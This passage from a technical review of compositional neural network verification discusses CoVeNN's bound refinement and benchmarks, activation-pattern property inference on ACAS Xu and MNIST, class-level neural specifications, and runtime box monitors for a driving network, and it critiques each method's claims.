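L_c = L_s - F·(L_s - L_o) and U_c = U_s + F·(U_o - U_s).

With F = 1, the candidate is the interval the verifier has already proved, so proving it again gains nothing. With F = 0, it is the interval between the two values found by the search. That interval is usually too narrow because gradient search can easily miss the true extremes, and the verifier cannot prove a false bound. A value of F between 0 and 1 gives a candidate that is tighter than the proved interval and has a reasonable chance of being true.

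The search and the proofs for each part start from the latest box at its input, so a tighter box at the first cut can help at the second within the same round. But a part's input box may still contain activations that no allowed input produces. At later cuts, a "reached" value is therefore one that the part produces from some point in its input box, and allowed inputs may never produce it.

Selecting only P neurons limits how many bounds the verifier must prove in each round. With P = 128 and three parts, there are 2 × 128 × 2 = 512 bounds per round, or up to 2,048 in four rounds. The verifier can check each bound separately, which Duong and colleagues describe as much faster in practice than proving the whole box at once.

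The width of a neuron's interval is a rough guide to whether the neuron matters, because a neuron with a wide interval may have almost no effect on the suffix, and one with a narrow interval may feed into large weights. CoVeNN's selection ignores the weights after the cut, unlike LayR's score for fully connected layers.

### When the verifier cannot prove a candidate bound

A failed attempt to prove a candidate bound still produces a usable bound. To prove that a neuron's value Y is at least the candidate lower bound L_c, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound l on Y - L_c. If l is zero or more, the candidate holds. If l is negative, the candidate is unproved, but Y ≥ L_c + l still holds, so CoVeNN stores L_c + l as the new lower bound. For a candidate upper bound U_c, the verifier computes a lower bound l on U_c - Y, and CoVeNN stores U_c - l as the new upper bound.

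Take a neuron with the coarse interval [-5, 5], and suppose that gradient search finds values from -2 to 2. With F = 0.5, the candidate bounds are

L_c = -2 - 0.5·(-2 + 5) = -3.5 and U_c = 2 + 0.5·(5 - 2) = 3.5.

Suppose the verifier falls short by 0.5 on each side, so l = -0.5 both times. It has then proved Y ≥ -4 and Y ≤ 4. CoVeNN stores [-4, 4], which is 20% narrower than the original interval. The true range lies somewhere between [-2, 2] and [-4, 4]. If the search finds the same values in the next round, the new candidate is [-3, 3]. (The paper's own example starts from the same two intervals and the same factor but gives [-3, 3] as the first candidate, which does not match its formula.)

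The verifier may also prove a tighter interval than the candidate. Take the block from the ten-block chain, with values measured from the neuron's central value. Interval arithmetic gives [-2, 2], and gradient search finds values as low as -1 and as high as 1. The candidate with F = 0.5 is [-1.5, 1.5]. A verifier that propagates linear bounds finds l = 0.5 on each side, so the stored interval becomes [-1, 1], which is the true range.

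As written, the pseudocode always replaces the old bound, even if the verifier's second attempt gives a looser one. If the verifier had fallen short by 2 in the first example, the new lower bound would be -5.5, which is valid but looser than the -5 it replaces. Keeping the tighter of the two bounds would be just as sound.

### Why a proof is sound and a failure is inconclusive

Throughout the run, each stored box contains all the activations that allowed inputs produce at its cut. This is true after the coarse pass if the underlying verifier is sound. CoVeNN later changes a bound only after the verifier has proved the new one for every point in the preceding box. That box contains all the real activations at its cut, so the new bound holds for all the real activations at the next cut. Neurons that CoVeNN did not select keep their old bounds, which remain valid.

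When the verifier proves the last part, the proof therefore covers a set that contains the exact image, and the property holds for the whole network by the composition rule. The gradient search only determines which bounds CoVeNN gives the verifier to prove, so a poor search can waste time or reduce precision but cannot produce a false proof.

If the proof of the last part fails, the property may still be true, because the activation that violates it may be one that no allowed input produces. CoVeNN does not check whether any allowed input produces that activation, so it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

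Running more rounds cannot always turn "unknown" into a proof. If CoVeNN cut the running example at its hidden layer, the coarse bounds would be [0, 4] for both neurons, and gradient search would find both 0 and 4. The candidate would equal the current box in every round, so the tool would eventually report "unknown" for a true property. A better underlying verifier would not help, because the limitation comes from using boxes. Boxes have the advantage of working with any activation function whose range the verifier can bound, although all seven networks in the experiment use only ReLUs.

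### The experiment

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on the three autoencoders described earlier and on four residual networks, also trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 properties for each network. For the residual networks, the predicted class had to stay the same under small changes to the image. Each run used the 24 GB graphics card and was limited to one hour and four rounds.

The table shows how many of the 20 properties each tool proved. The number after "ResNet" is the number of residual blocks. The results come from the version of the paper submitted for review. The conference slides give the same totals of 95, 45 and 14, and the abstract of the published paper gives the same numbers of networks and properties.

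| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parts | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 or 2 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet 6 | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
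| ResNet 12 | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet 18 | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet 36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 140 | | | | 95 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

Using NeuralSAT as its verifier, CoVeNN proved 81 more properties than NeuralSAT alone. Of these, 41 were on the autoencoders and 40 on the three larger residual networks. On the largest network, which has 110 layers and more than a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties after two cuts.

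The results don't show how difficulty depends on depth. Out of 20 properties for each network, CoVeNN proved 9 for the network with 12 blocks, 18 for the one with 18 and 13 for the one with 36. The networks were trained separately and the properties sampled at random, so some sets of properties may have been easier than others.

### Memory or precision

Duong and colleagues report in their abstract that CoVeNN verifies nearly seven times as many problems as state-of-the-art verifiers (95 against 14). This ratio depends heavily on the choice of networks. They looked for benchmarks that existing tools could not handle, and on the larger residual networks both verifiers ran out of memory. The ratio would be closer to 1 on a benchmark with more small networks, and it would not be finite on one with only the larger residual networks.

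CoVeNN avoids the memory problem because the verifier works on one part at a time, so peak memory use depends only on the part that needs the most. Without CoVeNN, the verifiers could also handle larger networks on a graphics card with more memory, but the experiment does not test how much larger. For the properties where the graphics card had run out of memory, Duong and colleagues also ran both verifiers on a CPU with 128 GB of memory. Either the operating system killed the run or a single bounding pass took more than 30 minutes. Two verifiers designed for CPUs, nnenum and Marabou, solved none of the 140 problems.

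A separate test used ten properties for each of six residual networks. The table shows how many each tool proved.

| Residual blocks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 7 |
| 18 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 8 |
| 36 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 6 |

Duong and colleagues conclude that CoVeNN matches the underlying verifier wherever that verifier can finish. Their main experiment supports this less than it seems to, because CoVeNN did not split the six-block network. It ran NeuralSAT on the original problem, so it could hardly have done worse than NeuralSAT alone. It probably did not split the three-block and nine-block networks either, since NeuralSAT can handle them.

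The experiment therefore shows that cutting makes some large problems solvable, but not how many properties can no longer be proved after a cut. Measuring that would require forcing a cut in networks that NeuralSAT can verify whole and counting the proofs that are lost. For the larger residual networks, nobody knows how many of the unproved properties could have been settled by verifying the whole network at once with enough memory.

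### What refinement adds

Without refinement, CoVeNN stops after the coarse pass. This version proved 45 properties, compared with 95 for the full algorithm. Of the 50 additional proofs, 41 are for the autoencoders and nine are for the residual network with 18 blocks. Refinement added no proofs for the networks with 12 and 36 blocks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tightening the boxes. In the pseudocode, the coarse pass only compares the computed output bounds with the property. Full verification of the suffix happens inside the refinement loop, so switching off refinement also removes that verification. Some of the 50 proofs might have succeeded with the coarse box and full verification of the suffix, which is the plain method that Li and colleagues propose. A version with full verification but no tightening would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

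The amount of tightening suggests that the answer differs between networks:

| Network | Neurons tightened | Reduction in their ranges | Rounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 90.6% | 31.2% | 2.1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 80.7% | 21.0% | 1.9 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.2 |
| ResNet 12 | 18.6% | 5.9% | 0.6 |
| ResNet 18 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| ResNet 36 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.5 |

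For the base and wide autoencoders, refinement narrowed most of the intervals substantially, which plausibly made the proofs possible. For the network with 18 blocks, it narrowed the intervals of only 6% of the neurons, by about 5%, yet the number of proofs doubled from 9 to 18. Either a few bounds had a large effect, or much of the increase came from the search of the suffix.

The averages also suggest why so many runs on the residual networks failed. For the network with 12 blocks, an average of 0.6 rounds per property is about 12 rounds in total. The coarse pass proved nine properties without any rounds, so the 11 unproved properties got roughly one round each. Those runs therefore probably reached the one-hour limit before the limit of four rounds, and more time might have produced more proofs.

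Duong and colleagues also varied P and F, with NeuralSAT as the verifier. With P = 64, CoVeNN proved only 83 properties because it tightened too few bounds in each round. With P = 256, it proved 91 or 92, depending on F, because verifying the additional bounds caused more runs to time out. P = 128 worked best, and switching between F = 1/3 and F = 1/2 at that setting changed the result by only one property. A candidate that is too tight does little harm, since CoVeNN loosens it to what the verifier can prove.

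The search for good values of P and F used the same 140 properties as the main results, so the total of 95 may be slightly higher than it would be on new properties. But even with the worst setting, the method proved 83, so the choice of parameters can't explain the large difference from the verifiers used alone.

The choice of underlying verifier matters more. On the residual networks, CoVeNN proved 51 properties with NeuralSAT and 49 with α,β-CROWN, but on the autoencoders it proved 44 with NeuralSAT and 10 with α,β-CROWN. Transposed convolutions, which the developers suspect, don't fully explain this gap. The deep autoencoder has two such layers and the base version has one, yet α,β-CROWN did slightly better than NeuralSAT on the deep version, with six proofs to five.

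### Unproved properties

Across all configurations, the experiments proved 98 of the 140 properties. For the other 42, no tool found a proof or a counterexample. Some of them may be false, in which case no refinement could have proved them.

Because the benchmark contains no property known to be false, it also doesn't show how much time CoVeNN would waste on one. The algorithm can't recognise a false property, so it would keep tightening boxes until it reached the time limit or the last round. To find out whether the network is unsafe, a user has to search for violating inputs with another tool.

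If a suffix proof fails and the verifier finds an activation in the box at which the suffix violates the property, that activation shows which bounds would have to move to exclude it. CoVeNN does not use this information and again selects the widest neurons in the next round. Duong and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to use such counterexamples to decide which bounds to tighten.

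## Inferring the interface from activation patterns

CoVeNN computes its boxes from the input side and tightens the widest intervals first, whether or not the suffix depends on them. A user can also guess an interface set by running the network on many inputs and recording which hidden neurons are on when the output is acceptable. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) proposed this method in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* and tried it on a network that issues turn advisories to drones.

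### On/off conditions at one layer

An activation pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In a layer pattern, all the constrained neurons belong to one layer. Gopinath and colleagues call a layer pattern a layer property when every input that satisfies it gives an acceptable output. They count a neuron as on only when its output is above zero, so a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as off.

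A pattern places one inequality, z > 0 or z ≤ 0, on the pre-activation of each listed neuron. At its own layer, it is therefore a convex set, specifically a box whose bounds are all zero or infinite. To show that the prefix's outputs stay inside this box, a verifier has to prove only one bound for each listed neuron.

The same pattern is usually more complicated in the input space. Suppose a neuron in the layer after ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) from the L-shaped example has the pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) - 0.5, which equals |x| - 0.5. "On" is one inequality at that layer, but the inputs that satisfy it form two separate intervals, x < -0.5 and x > 0.5. In general, fixing the on/off status of every earlier neuron makes the earlier layers linear, so the pattern becomes a set of linear inequalities on the inputs, which describe a convex region. The full pattern is the union of these regions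 over all combinations of earlier statuses. A short condition at a late layer can therefore cover up to 2^N input regions, where N is the number of earlier neurons, although many combinations may be impossible.

The drawback is that "on" sets no upper limit on a neuron's value. In the running example, the pattern "both on" contains (4, 4) and (100, 100), so we can't use it to prove y ≤ 1.5 for the suffix. Patterns are better suited to properties that compare outputs, such as one class scoring higher than another, but they may still have to list many neurons. Suppose the suffix is a single linear layer, and the lead of one class over another is c + w1·h1 + ... + wn·hn. Since a neuron that is on can take any positive value, this lead stays positive throughout the pattern only if the pattern lists every neuron with a negative weight as off.

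A solver can partly get around this by keeping the prefix in the query and using the known constraints on the inputs, because the definition of a layer property covers only activations that some network input produces. In the running example, the solver could then derive y ≤ 1.5 from "both on", but only by solving the original problem.

### Learning the pattern with a decision tree

The inference procedure works as follows:

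1. Run the network on every input in a dataset. Record the on/off status of each neuron in the chosen layer, and whether the output satisfies the property.
2. Train a decision tree to predict from these statuses whether the property holds. Each node tests one neuron, so each path from the root to a leaf is a layer pattern.
3. Keep the pure paths, meaning those for which every recorded input that follows the path has an acceptable output.
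4. Rank them by support, the number of recorded inputs that follow them.
5. Have a solver try to prove that each pattern implies the property, starting with the highest support.
6. If the solver finds a counterexample, strengthen the pattern and try again.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose first layer computes ReLU(x1 - x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). The property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second. Of five recorded inputs, two turn the first neuron on and the second off, and both satisfy the property. Two others turn both neurons on, but only one of them satisfies it, so that path is impure. The procedure keeps the pattern "first on, second off", which has a support of two. It is easy to prove that this pattern implies the property, because the outputs under it are 0.5·(x1 - x2) and -0.5·(x1 - x2), and the first neuron is on only when x1 - x2 is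 positive.

To strengthen a pattern, the procedure first adds every neuron in the layer that has the same status for all recorded inputs following the pattern. This shrinks the set of activations that satisfy the pattern but leaves its support unchanged. If the proof still fails, the procedure takes one supporting input and fixes every neuron in the layer to its status for that input. If that fails too, it discards the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding the solver's counterexamples to the data and training a new tree, but warned that this may take too many solver calls.

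They use the opposite strategy to find minimal patterns, from which no neuron can be dropped without losing the implication. The algorithm starts with the statuses of all neurons for one input. It removes the constraints on whole layers, beginning with the last, until the proof fails. It then restores the layer that caused the failure and removes the constraints on its neurons one at a time. This takes at most one solver call per layer plus one per neuron in the largest layer. The resulting patterns include every neuron in the layers before the restored one, so they describe convex and often very small input regions.

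### Neither half of the proof comes from the data

The composition rule requires the solver to prove that every allowed input follows the pattern (the prefix proof) and that the pattern implies the output property (the suffix proof). The recorded inputs make both claims plausible at best. A pure path may have a counterexample that is missing from the dataset, and an input region may contain points outside the pattern even if all its recorded inputs follow it.

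Adding a neuron to the pattern makes the suffix proof easier because the set is smaller, but it also adds a bound that the prefix proof must establish. If the pattern needs strengthening after the solver has completed the prefix proof, the solver has to extend that proof to the added neurons.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, relative angle, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and either recommends one of four turns or reports "clear of conflict". One implementation uses 45 neural networks. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of them, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. They had 384,221 recorded inputs, and learning the trees took an average of 45 seconds per layer.

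They tested three properties, each requiring "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs. For each property, they learned patterns at every layer and chose the one that covered the most recorded inputs in the region. All three times they chose the same pattern at layer 5, which covers about 109,000 of the recorded inputs, or 28%. They used Reluplex as the solver.

| Property | Whole network at once | Recorded inputs in the region that follow the pattern | How the proof was divided | Time |
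|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | Suffix proof; prefix proof | 5 minutes; 2 minutes |
| 2 | No result after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | Pieces around covered inputs; rest of the region | 1 hour; longest job 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 256 of 441 | Pieces around covered inputs; rest of the region | Within 6 minutes; longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |

The proof of Property 1 truly splits the network by depth. The original pattern did not imply the output property, and the suffix proof succeeded only after Gopinath and colleagues strengthened the pattern to constrain 48 of the 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved that every input in the region follows the stronger pattern. The two proofs together took seven minutes, less than a quarter of the time for verifying the whole network. Learning the trees at all layers took another 4.5 minutes, bringing the total to 11.5 minutes,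 still well under half the whole-network time.

For properties 2 and 3, many recorded inputs in the region did not follow the pattern, so the prefix proof could not succeed. Gopinath and colleagues instead divided the input region, using the statuses of the neurons up to layer 5 for each recorded input that followed the pattern. Inputs with the same statuses form a convex piece on which the network is linear through that layer, so few ReLU decisions remain. They checked these pieces in parallel with Reluplex.

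The rest of the region was harder to describe, because it is what remains after removing many polytopes. They used a linear program to find the box with the largest sum of side lengths inside each polytope. To ensure that the whole box satisfies an inequality a·x ≤ b, the program uses the upper end of the interval for each input with a positive coefficient and the lower end for each input with a negative one. They then divided the part of the region outside these boxes and checked it in parallel. The boxes don't fill the polytopes, so some points were checked twice, but the division leaves no gaps.

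The proofs of properties 2 and 3 are therefore complete if every job succeeded. Gopinath and colleagues present both proofs as successful, but they report neither the number of jobs nor the total computing time. On their eight-core server, the longest job may have taken much less time than all the jobs combined.

These two proofs use the layer-5 pattern only to help choose the pieces, not as an interface set. The pattern does not imply the output property unless it is strengthened, so the solver checked each piece directly against that property. The proofs combine splitting the inputs with splitting ReLU cases, and only property 1 shows a gain from cutting the network by depth.

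### A pattern with 48 neurons out of 50

With 48 of its 50 neurons constrained, layer 5 has at most four possible on/off combinations instead of 2^50. This makes the suffix proof much easier, because the 50 ReLUs in layer 6 are almost the only undecided ones after the cut. But the pattern is useless for any input region in which any of the 48 neurons changes status. Property 1 allows considerable variation in distance and speed, but the intruder's heading may vary by only 0.01 radians. Property 3 allows every heading, and no single pattern covered its recorded inputs.

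The paper does not make clear where the 48 constraints came from, which affects how specific the strengthened pattern is. It mentions two strengthening steps, but the second step as defined would fix all 50 neurons. If the 48 neurons are those on which all supporting inputs agree, the pattern covers 109,000 recorded inputs, and more than a quarter of the dataset has nearly the same neuron statuses at layer 5. If they come from a single input, the pattern could cover far fewer of them. Some of the 48 constraints may also be unnecessary. Dropping them one at a time would show which, but if each attempt took as long as the original suffix proof, the search would take four hours.

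All three properties also concern "clear of conflict", the advisory with by far the most recorded inputs. The patterns for the other advisories are much more fragmented. For "weak left", the tree at layer 5 produced 776 patterns that together cover 3,742 inputs, and the largest covers only 120. Proving a property over a region where the network should advise "weak left" would probably require many patterns, each with its own suffix proof.

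The timings also come from Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that newer ones have replaced. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes the progress since then as dramatic, with the deepest network in the annual competition growing from 6 layers to 21. The comparison of 7 minutes with 31 is fair in that it uses the same solver for both, but it doesn't show that a split would save time with a current verifier. If a current verifier could prove property 1 on the whole network in a few seconds, learning the trees alone would take longer than the proof.

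### Thresholds and the Prophecy tool

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into an automated tool with a newer solver, Marabou. Its rules can compare a neuron's value with a learned threshold, such as h ≤ 3.86, as well as with zero. A threshold rule is a box with some sides missing, so it can limit how large an activation becomes. It still can't prove the running example, because no box at that cut can.

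Prophecy's proofs cover fewer inputs than its rules do. The tool draws a box around the supporting inputs and another around their activations at the chosen layer, then uses Marabou to check whether another class can score higher within these boxes. If any query fails or times out, the tool shrinks the activation box to the values of one supporting input and, if necessary, fixes the input too. The final attempt always succeeds because it checks a single input that the network is already known to classify as required. A "proved" result can therefore cover a large region or only one image. Even on the first attempt, the proof excludes inputs that follow the rule but lie outside the boxes.

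The examples come from a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons:

- A rule for the digit 2 constrains 15 on/off statuses in the 32-neuron layer and covers 917 training images. On the first attempt Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.
- A rule for the digit 5 has 12 thresholds on the 10-neuron layer and covers 4,332 training images. Marabou proved it on the first attempt in 15 seconds.

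The second result is weaker than it sounds. The final layer has ten neurons for ten digits, so it is presumably the output layer, which leaves almost nothing for the suffix to compute. The thresholds require neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 but allow neuron 9 to reach 2,664. If these are the class scores, the rule alone allows 9 to score higher than 5, so the proof must depend on the recorded boxes.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of 497 images of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had misclassified. Learning the rules took 81 seconds. CLIP correctly classified every training image that satisfied a rule for correct classification, but only 67% of the test images that satisfied it. Of the test images that satisfied a rule for misclassification, CLIP misclassified 36%. With over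 500 times as many activations per image as there were images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that separate the training images by chance. Gopinath and colleagues did not try to prove these rules, and the test results suggest that most attempts would have failed.

The 2025 paper lists compositional verification as an application and refers to the ACAS Xu study, but reports no new split proofs.

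### Patterns that describe a whole class

A layer pattern from a decision tree covers one group of inputs at one layer. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead look for a single pattern per class across all layers. They want to replace the usual robustness specification, which covers only small neighbourhoods of known images. In MNIST, even the two closest images of the same digit differ in some pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest perturbation in the 2021 competition. Proving robustness around every training image would therefore guarantee almost nothing about new images.

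Their method computes the share of a class's training images for which each neuron is on. The pattern includes the neuron as on if this share is at least δ, and as off if it is at most 1 - δ. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that have the same status for every training image of the class. A lower δ adds neurons, which makes the pattern more specific. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1.

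| δ | Images of the digit 1 (of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each listed neuron has its usual status for at least 99% of the training images, but the exceptions occur on different images, so only 84% of the test images follow the entire pattern. Marabou proved that every input in the input space that follows the pattern receives the label 1. It also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at this δ, whereas at δ = 1 Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that follows both patterns.

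The 84% that the abstract reports for MNIST applies only to the digit 1, the digit with the highest share. The share ranges from 71% to 82% for the other digits and is 78% over the whole test set. The reported proof of correct classification over the entire input space also covers only the digit 1.

In compositional terms, this is a suffix proof without a prefix proof, and the pattern spans several layers instead of lying at one cut. Nothing guarantees that a whole region of inputs follows the pattern, so to apply the proof, a user has to run the network on each input and check whether it does.

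The same limitation applies to the experiments that combine patterns with small neighbourhoods. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST inputs that the competition networks were known to misclassify after a change of at most 0.05 per pixel. Among changed images that follow the pattern with δ = 0.99, six of the seven were provably robust to changes of up to 0.3. The misclassified images still exist, but they don't follow the pattern. A prefix proof for any of these neighbourhoods would fail, because the original property is false there.

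The CIFAR-10 experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. No pattern existed at δ = 1, but δ = 0.9 allowed a proof of robustness against one wrong class for three of seven inputs, with input changes of up to 0.12. More varied images thus require a lower δ. On MNIST, lowering δ sharply reduced the share of images that follow the pattern.

### Objections from CoVeNN's developers

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues write that learning the tree in the 2019 method is slow and takes exponential time in the number of neurons. The measured times don't support this, since learning the trees took 45 seconds per layer for ACAS Xu and 81 seconds for the much wider CLIP layer. The proofs can take exponential time, but so can those that CoVeNN needs from its verifier.

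They also object that the user selects the single layer by hand. In the ACAS Xu study, however, Gopinath and colleagues learned patterns at every layer and used coverage to choose one, though this still splits the network only once. The objection that patterns record only whether ReLUs are on or off applies to the 2019 version, and Prophecy's thresholds largely resolve it.

The lack of iterative refinement is a more serious problem. Strengthening always shrinks the pattern to help the suffix proof. If the prefix proof then fails, the method has no step for removing the constraint that caused the failure, although a weaker constraint might be enough for both proofs.

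The method depends on data, as Duong and colleagues say, but it needs less of it than they imply. The network's own outputs serve as labels for the tree, so a user could sample unlabelled inputs from the region in question. They also object that the networks are small and that the method doesn't support residual networks. The ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and the largest network in the experiments with proved patterns has 2,568, while CoVeNN's largest has more than a million. In a network that large, a single layer can contain thousands of neurons, and if a pattern again had to constrain nearly all of them, the prefix proof would need thousands of bounds.

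## Interface sets drawn around recorded activations and monitored at run time

For a network that steers a car from camera images, the prefix proof can be infeasible for two reasons. The prefix may be too large for any verifier, and nobody can write "images in which the road bends right" as inequalities on pixels. Cheng and colleagues, who studied such a network from Audi, found that if every pixel may take any value instead, verification always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without textures.

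In their alternative, engineers run the network on the training data, record the activations at a layer near the output and enclose them in a set. A verifier then proves that the suffix meets its specification for every activation in that set. No proof covers the prefix, so a monitor raises an alarm at run time whenever a new activation falls outside the set.

### What holds while the monitor is silent

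The verifier has proved the following statement:

> For every input x, if P(x) is in I, then f(x) is in Y.

This approach requires proving only the second premise of the composition rule. The monitor checks the first premise for each input at run time, so that premise doesn't have to be proved for all inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that cause an alarm, and it doesn't limit how often alarms occur, so the vehicle needs a safe fallback.

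The guarantee holds for any set on which the suffix proof succeeds, and the training data only helps engineers choose a set that new activations will rarely leave. But the monitor must check exactly the set that the verifier used. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a simple monitor that stores each neuron's smallest and largest recorded values and widens the range by a buffer δ at each end. If engineers later increase δ to reduce alarms, they have to repeat the suffix proof. Rounding errors in the prefix can't invalidate the guarantee, as they can with a prefix proof, because the monitor reads the activations that the deployed network computes.

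Suppose the training data for the running example consists of the four inputs in which x1 and x2 are each 0.5 or -0.5. The smallest box around their activations is [1, 3] × [1, 3]. The suffix proof succeeds because y is at most 1 on this box. But the monitor raises an alarm whenever |x1| + |x2| > 1, which is half of the input square. These alarms are all false, because the property holds there too. Engineers can widen the box equally on all sides only up to [0.5, 3.5] × [0.5, 3.5], the limit for y ≤ 1.5 found earlier, and 12.5% of inputs would still cause alarms. A monitor that checks h1 + h2 ≤ 7 instead would never raise an alarm.

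### Audi's waypoint network

The Audi network takes camera images as input and computes the next waypoint and orientation for an automated vehicle. It serves as a standby for other systems. Cheng and colleagues presented the study at the DATE conference in 2020. They used data from one segment of the German A9 motorway, recorded in different lanes and weather conditions.

One property to be proved was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. A classifier c expresses the condition on the road. It reads the activations at the cut and is trained to output 1 if the road in the image bends right. People can label its training data by looking at the images. Because c and the suffix S read the same activations, a single query can check whether the interface set I contains an h with c(h) = 1 for which S(h) is unsafe.

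Two lemmas state when the answer "no" proves the property for all images, and both assume that the classifier is right about every possible image. In the first lemma, h ranges over all vectors, so the verifier can ignore the prefix. The second restricts h to a set that is certain to contain every activation the prefix can produce, such as one from bound propagation. If that set is too coarse, Cheng and colleagues replace it with the set drawn around the recorded activations. This smaller set may miss activations from new images, so it needs a monitor.

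The layers near the output contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is affine after training, so a mixed-integer program could encode them exactly. With this method, Cheng and colleagues conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. Other possible explanations are that the set contains activations that no image produces, or that the classifier outputs 1 for bends so slight that steering straight is reasonable. They don't report an image on which the network makes this mistake, so the failed proof doesn't show which explanation is correct.

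Plain boxes were often too coarse, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the activations of each pair of adjacent neurons. This adds 2(n - 1) inequalities for n neurons. Monitoring these differences takes little computation, because common software libraries compute them all in one instruction. The choice of pairs is somewhat arbitrary because neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order, and bounding other pairs might tighten the set more.

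For some conditions the method failed at an earlier step, because the classifier could not learn them. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network's late layers discard information that its output doesn't need. Cutting the network at an earlier layer might preserve the information, but it would make the suffix larger and would not necessarily make the property provable. If the computed waypoint really doesn't depend on vehicles in the next lane, the network probably violates a requirement that the waypoint avoid them.

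### The error table and the statistical guarantee

A real classifier makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues divide all images into four cases with these probabilities:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs 1 | α: the proof covers the image | β: the proof covers the image unnecessarily |
| Classifier outputs 0 | γ: the proof misses the image | 1 - α - β - γ: the property requires nothing |

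They claim a statistical guarantee with probability 1 - γ, and the reasoning is sound within its limits. If the monitor raises no alarm and the classifier outputs 1, the proof rules out a violation. A violation without an alarm therefore requires a right bend that the classifier misses, which has probability γ. Images in the β case can make the suffix proof harder, but they don't weaken the guarantee.

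However, 1 - γ is a share of all images, including those to which the property doesn't apply. Suppose the road bends right in 5% of images and the classifier detects four fifths of these bends. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof doesn't cover one right bend in five. A classifier that always outputs 0 would give a 95% guarantee, but its proof would cover no right bends. The share of right bends that the proof doesn't cover, γ/(α + γ), is more informative.

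Cheng and colleagues give no estimate of γ. The training images can't provide one, because the method requires the classifier to be perfect on them. Finding no missed bends in 3,000 independent images from outside the training set would show with 95% confidence that γ is at most about 0.1%. Successive frames from one stretch of motorway are far from independent, so they would support a much weaker conclusion. The estimate would also apply only to roads and weather like those in the test.

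The paper also requires the network to behave safely on every training image the classifier misses. The bound doesn't need this condition, since it already counts every missed bend as a possible violation. The condition also doesn't show that the network is safe on new images the classifier misses.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends monitoring system states with a clear meaning instead of neural activations, so that engineers can trace each monitor to a requirement. It acknowledges that such a monitor is valid only if the system represents those states correctly. For the Audi property, something would still have to recognise a right bend reliably.

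### How often monitors raise alarms

Most later work uses these monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than to support a suffix proof. Detection needs a tight set that excludes unfamiliar inputs. A conditional proof remains valid even if an unfamiliar input lands inside the set, so engineers can use the largest set on which the suffix is provably safe. A tight set can still help when the proof relies on a learned classifier, because the classifier may be unreliable on unfamiliar images.

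In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling developed box monitors independently of the Audi study. They group the recorded activations of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Checking a new input took less than a millisecond, even with several monitored layers. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by about 9% eliminated false alarms but made the monitor miss more unknown digits. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) gives a practical limit of around 200 neurons for an earlier monitor based on on/off patterns.

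Henzinger and colleagues also tried adding constraints on the difference and sum of every pair of neurons. Boxes on four layers detected more unknown digits than these tighter sets did on one layer, with fewer false alarms and in 2 seconds instead of 121. This is consistent with the Audi result, because difference constraints at the cut shrink the set on which the suffix has to be verified, while monitoring an earlier layer can catch more unusual inputs but leaves that set unchanged.

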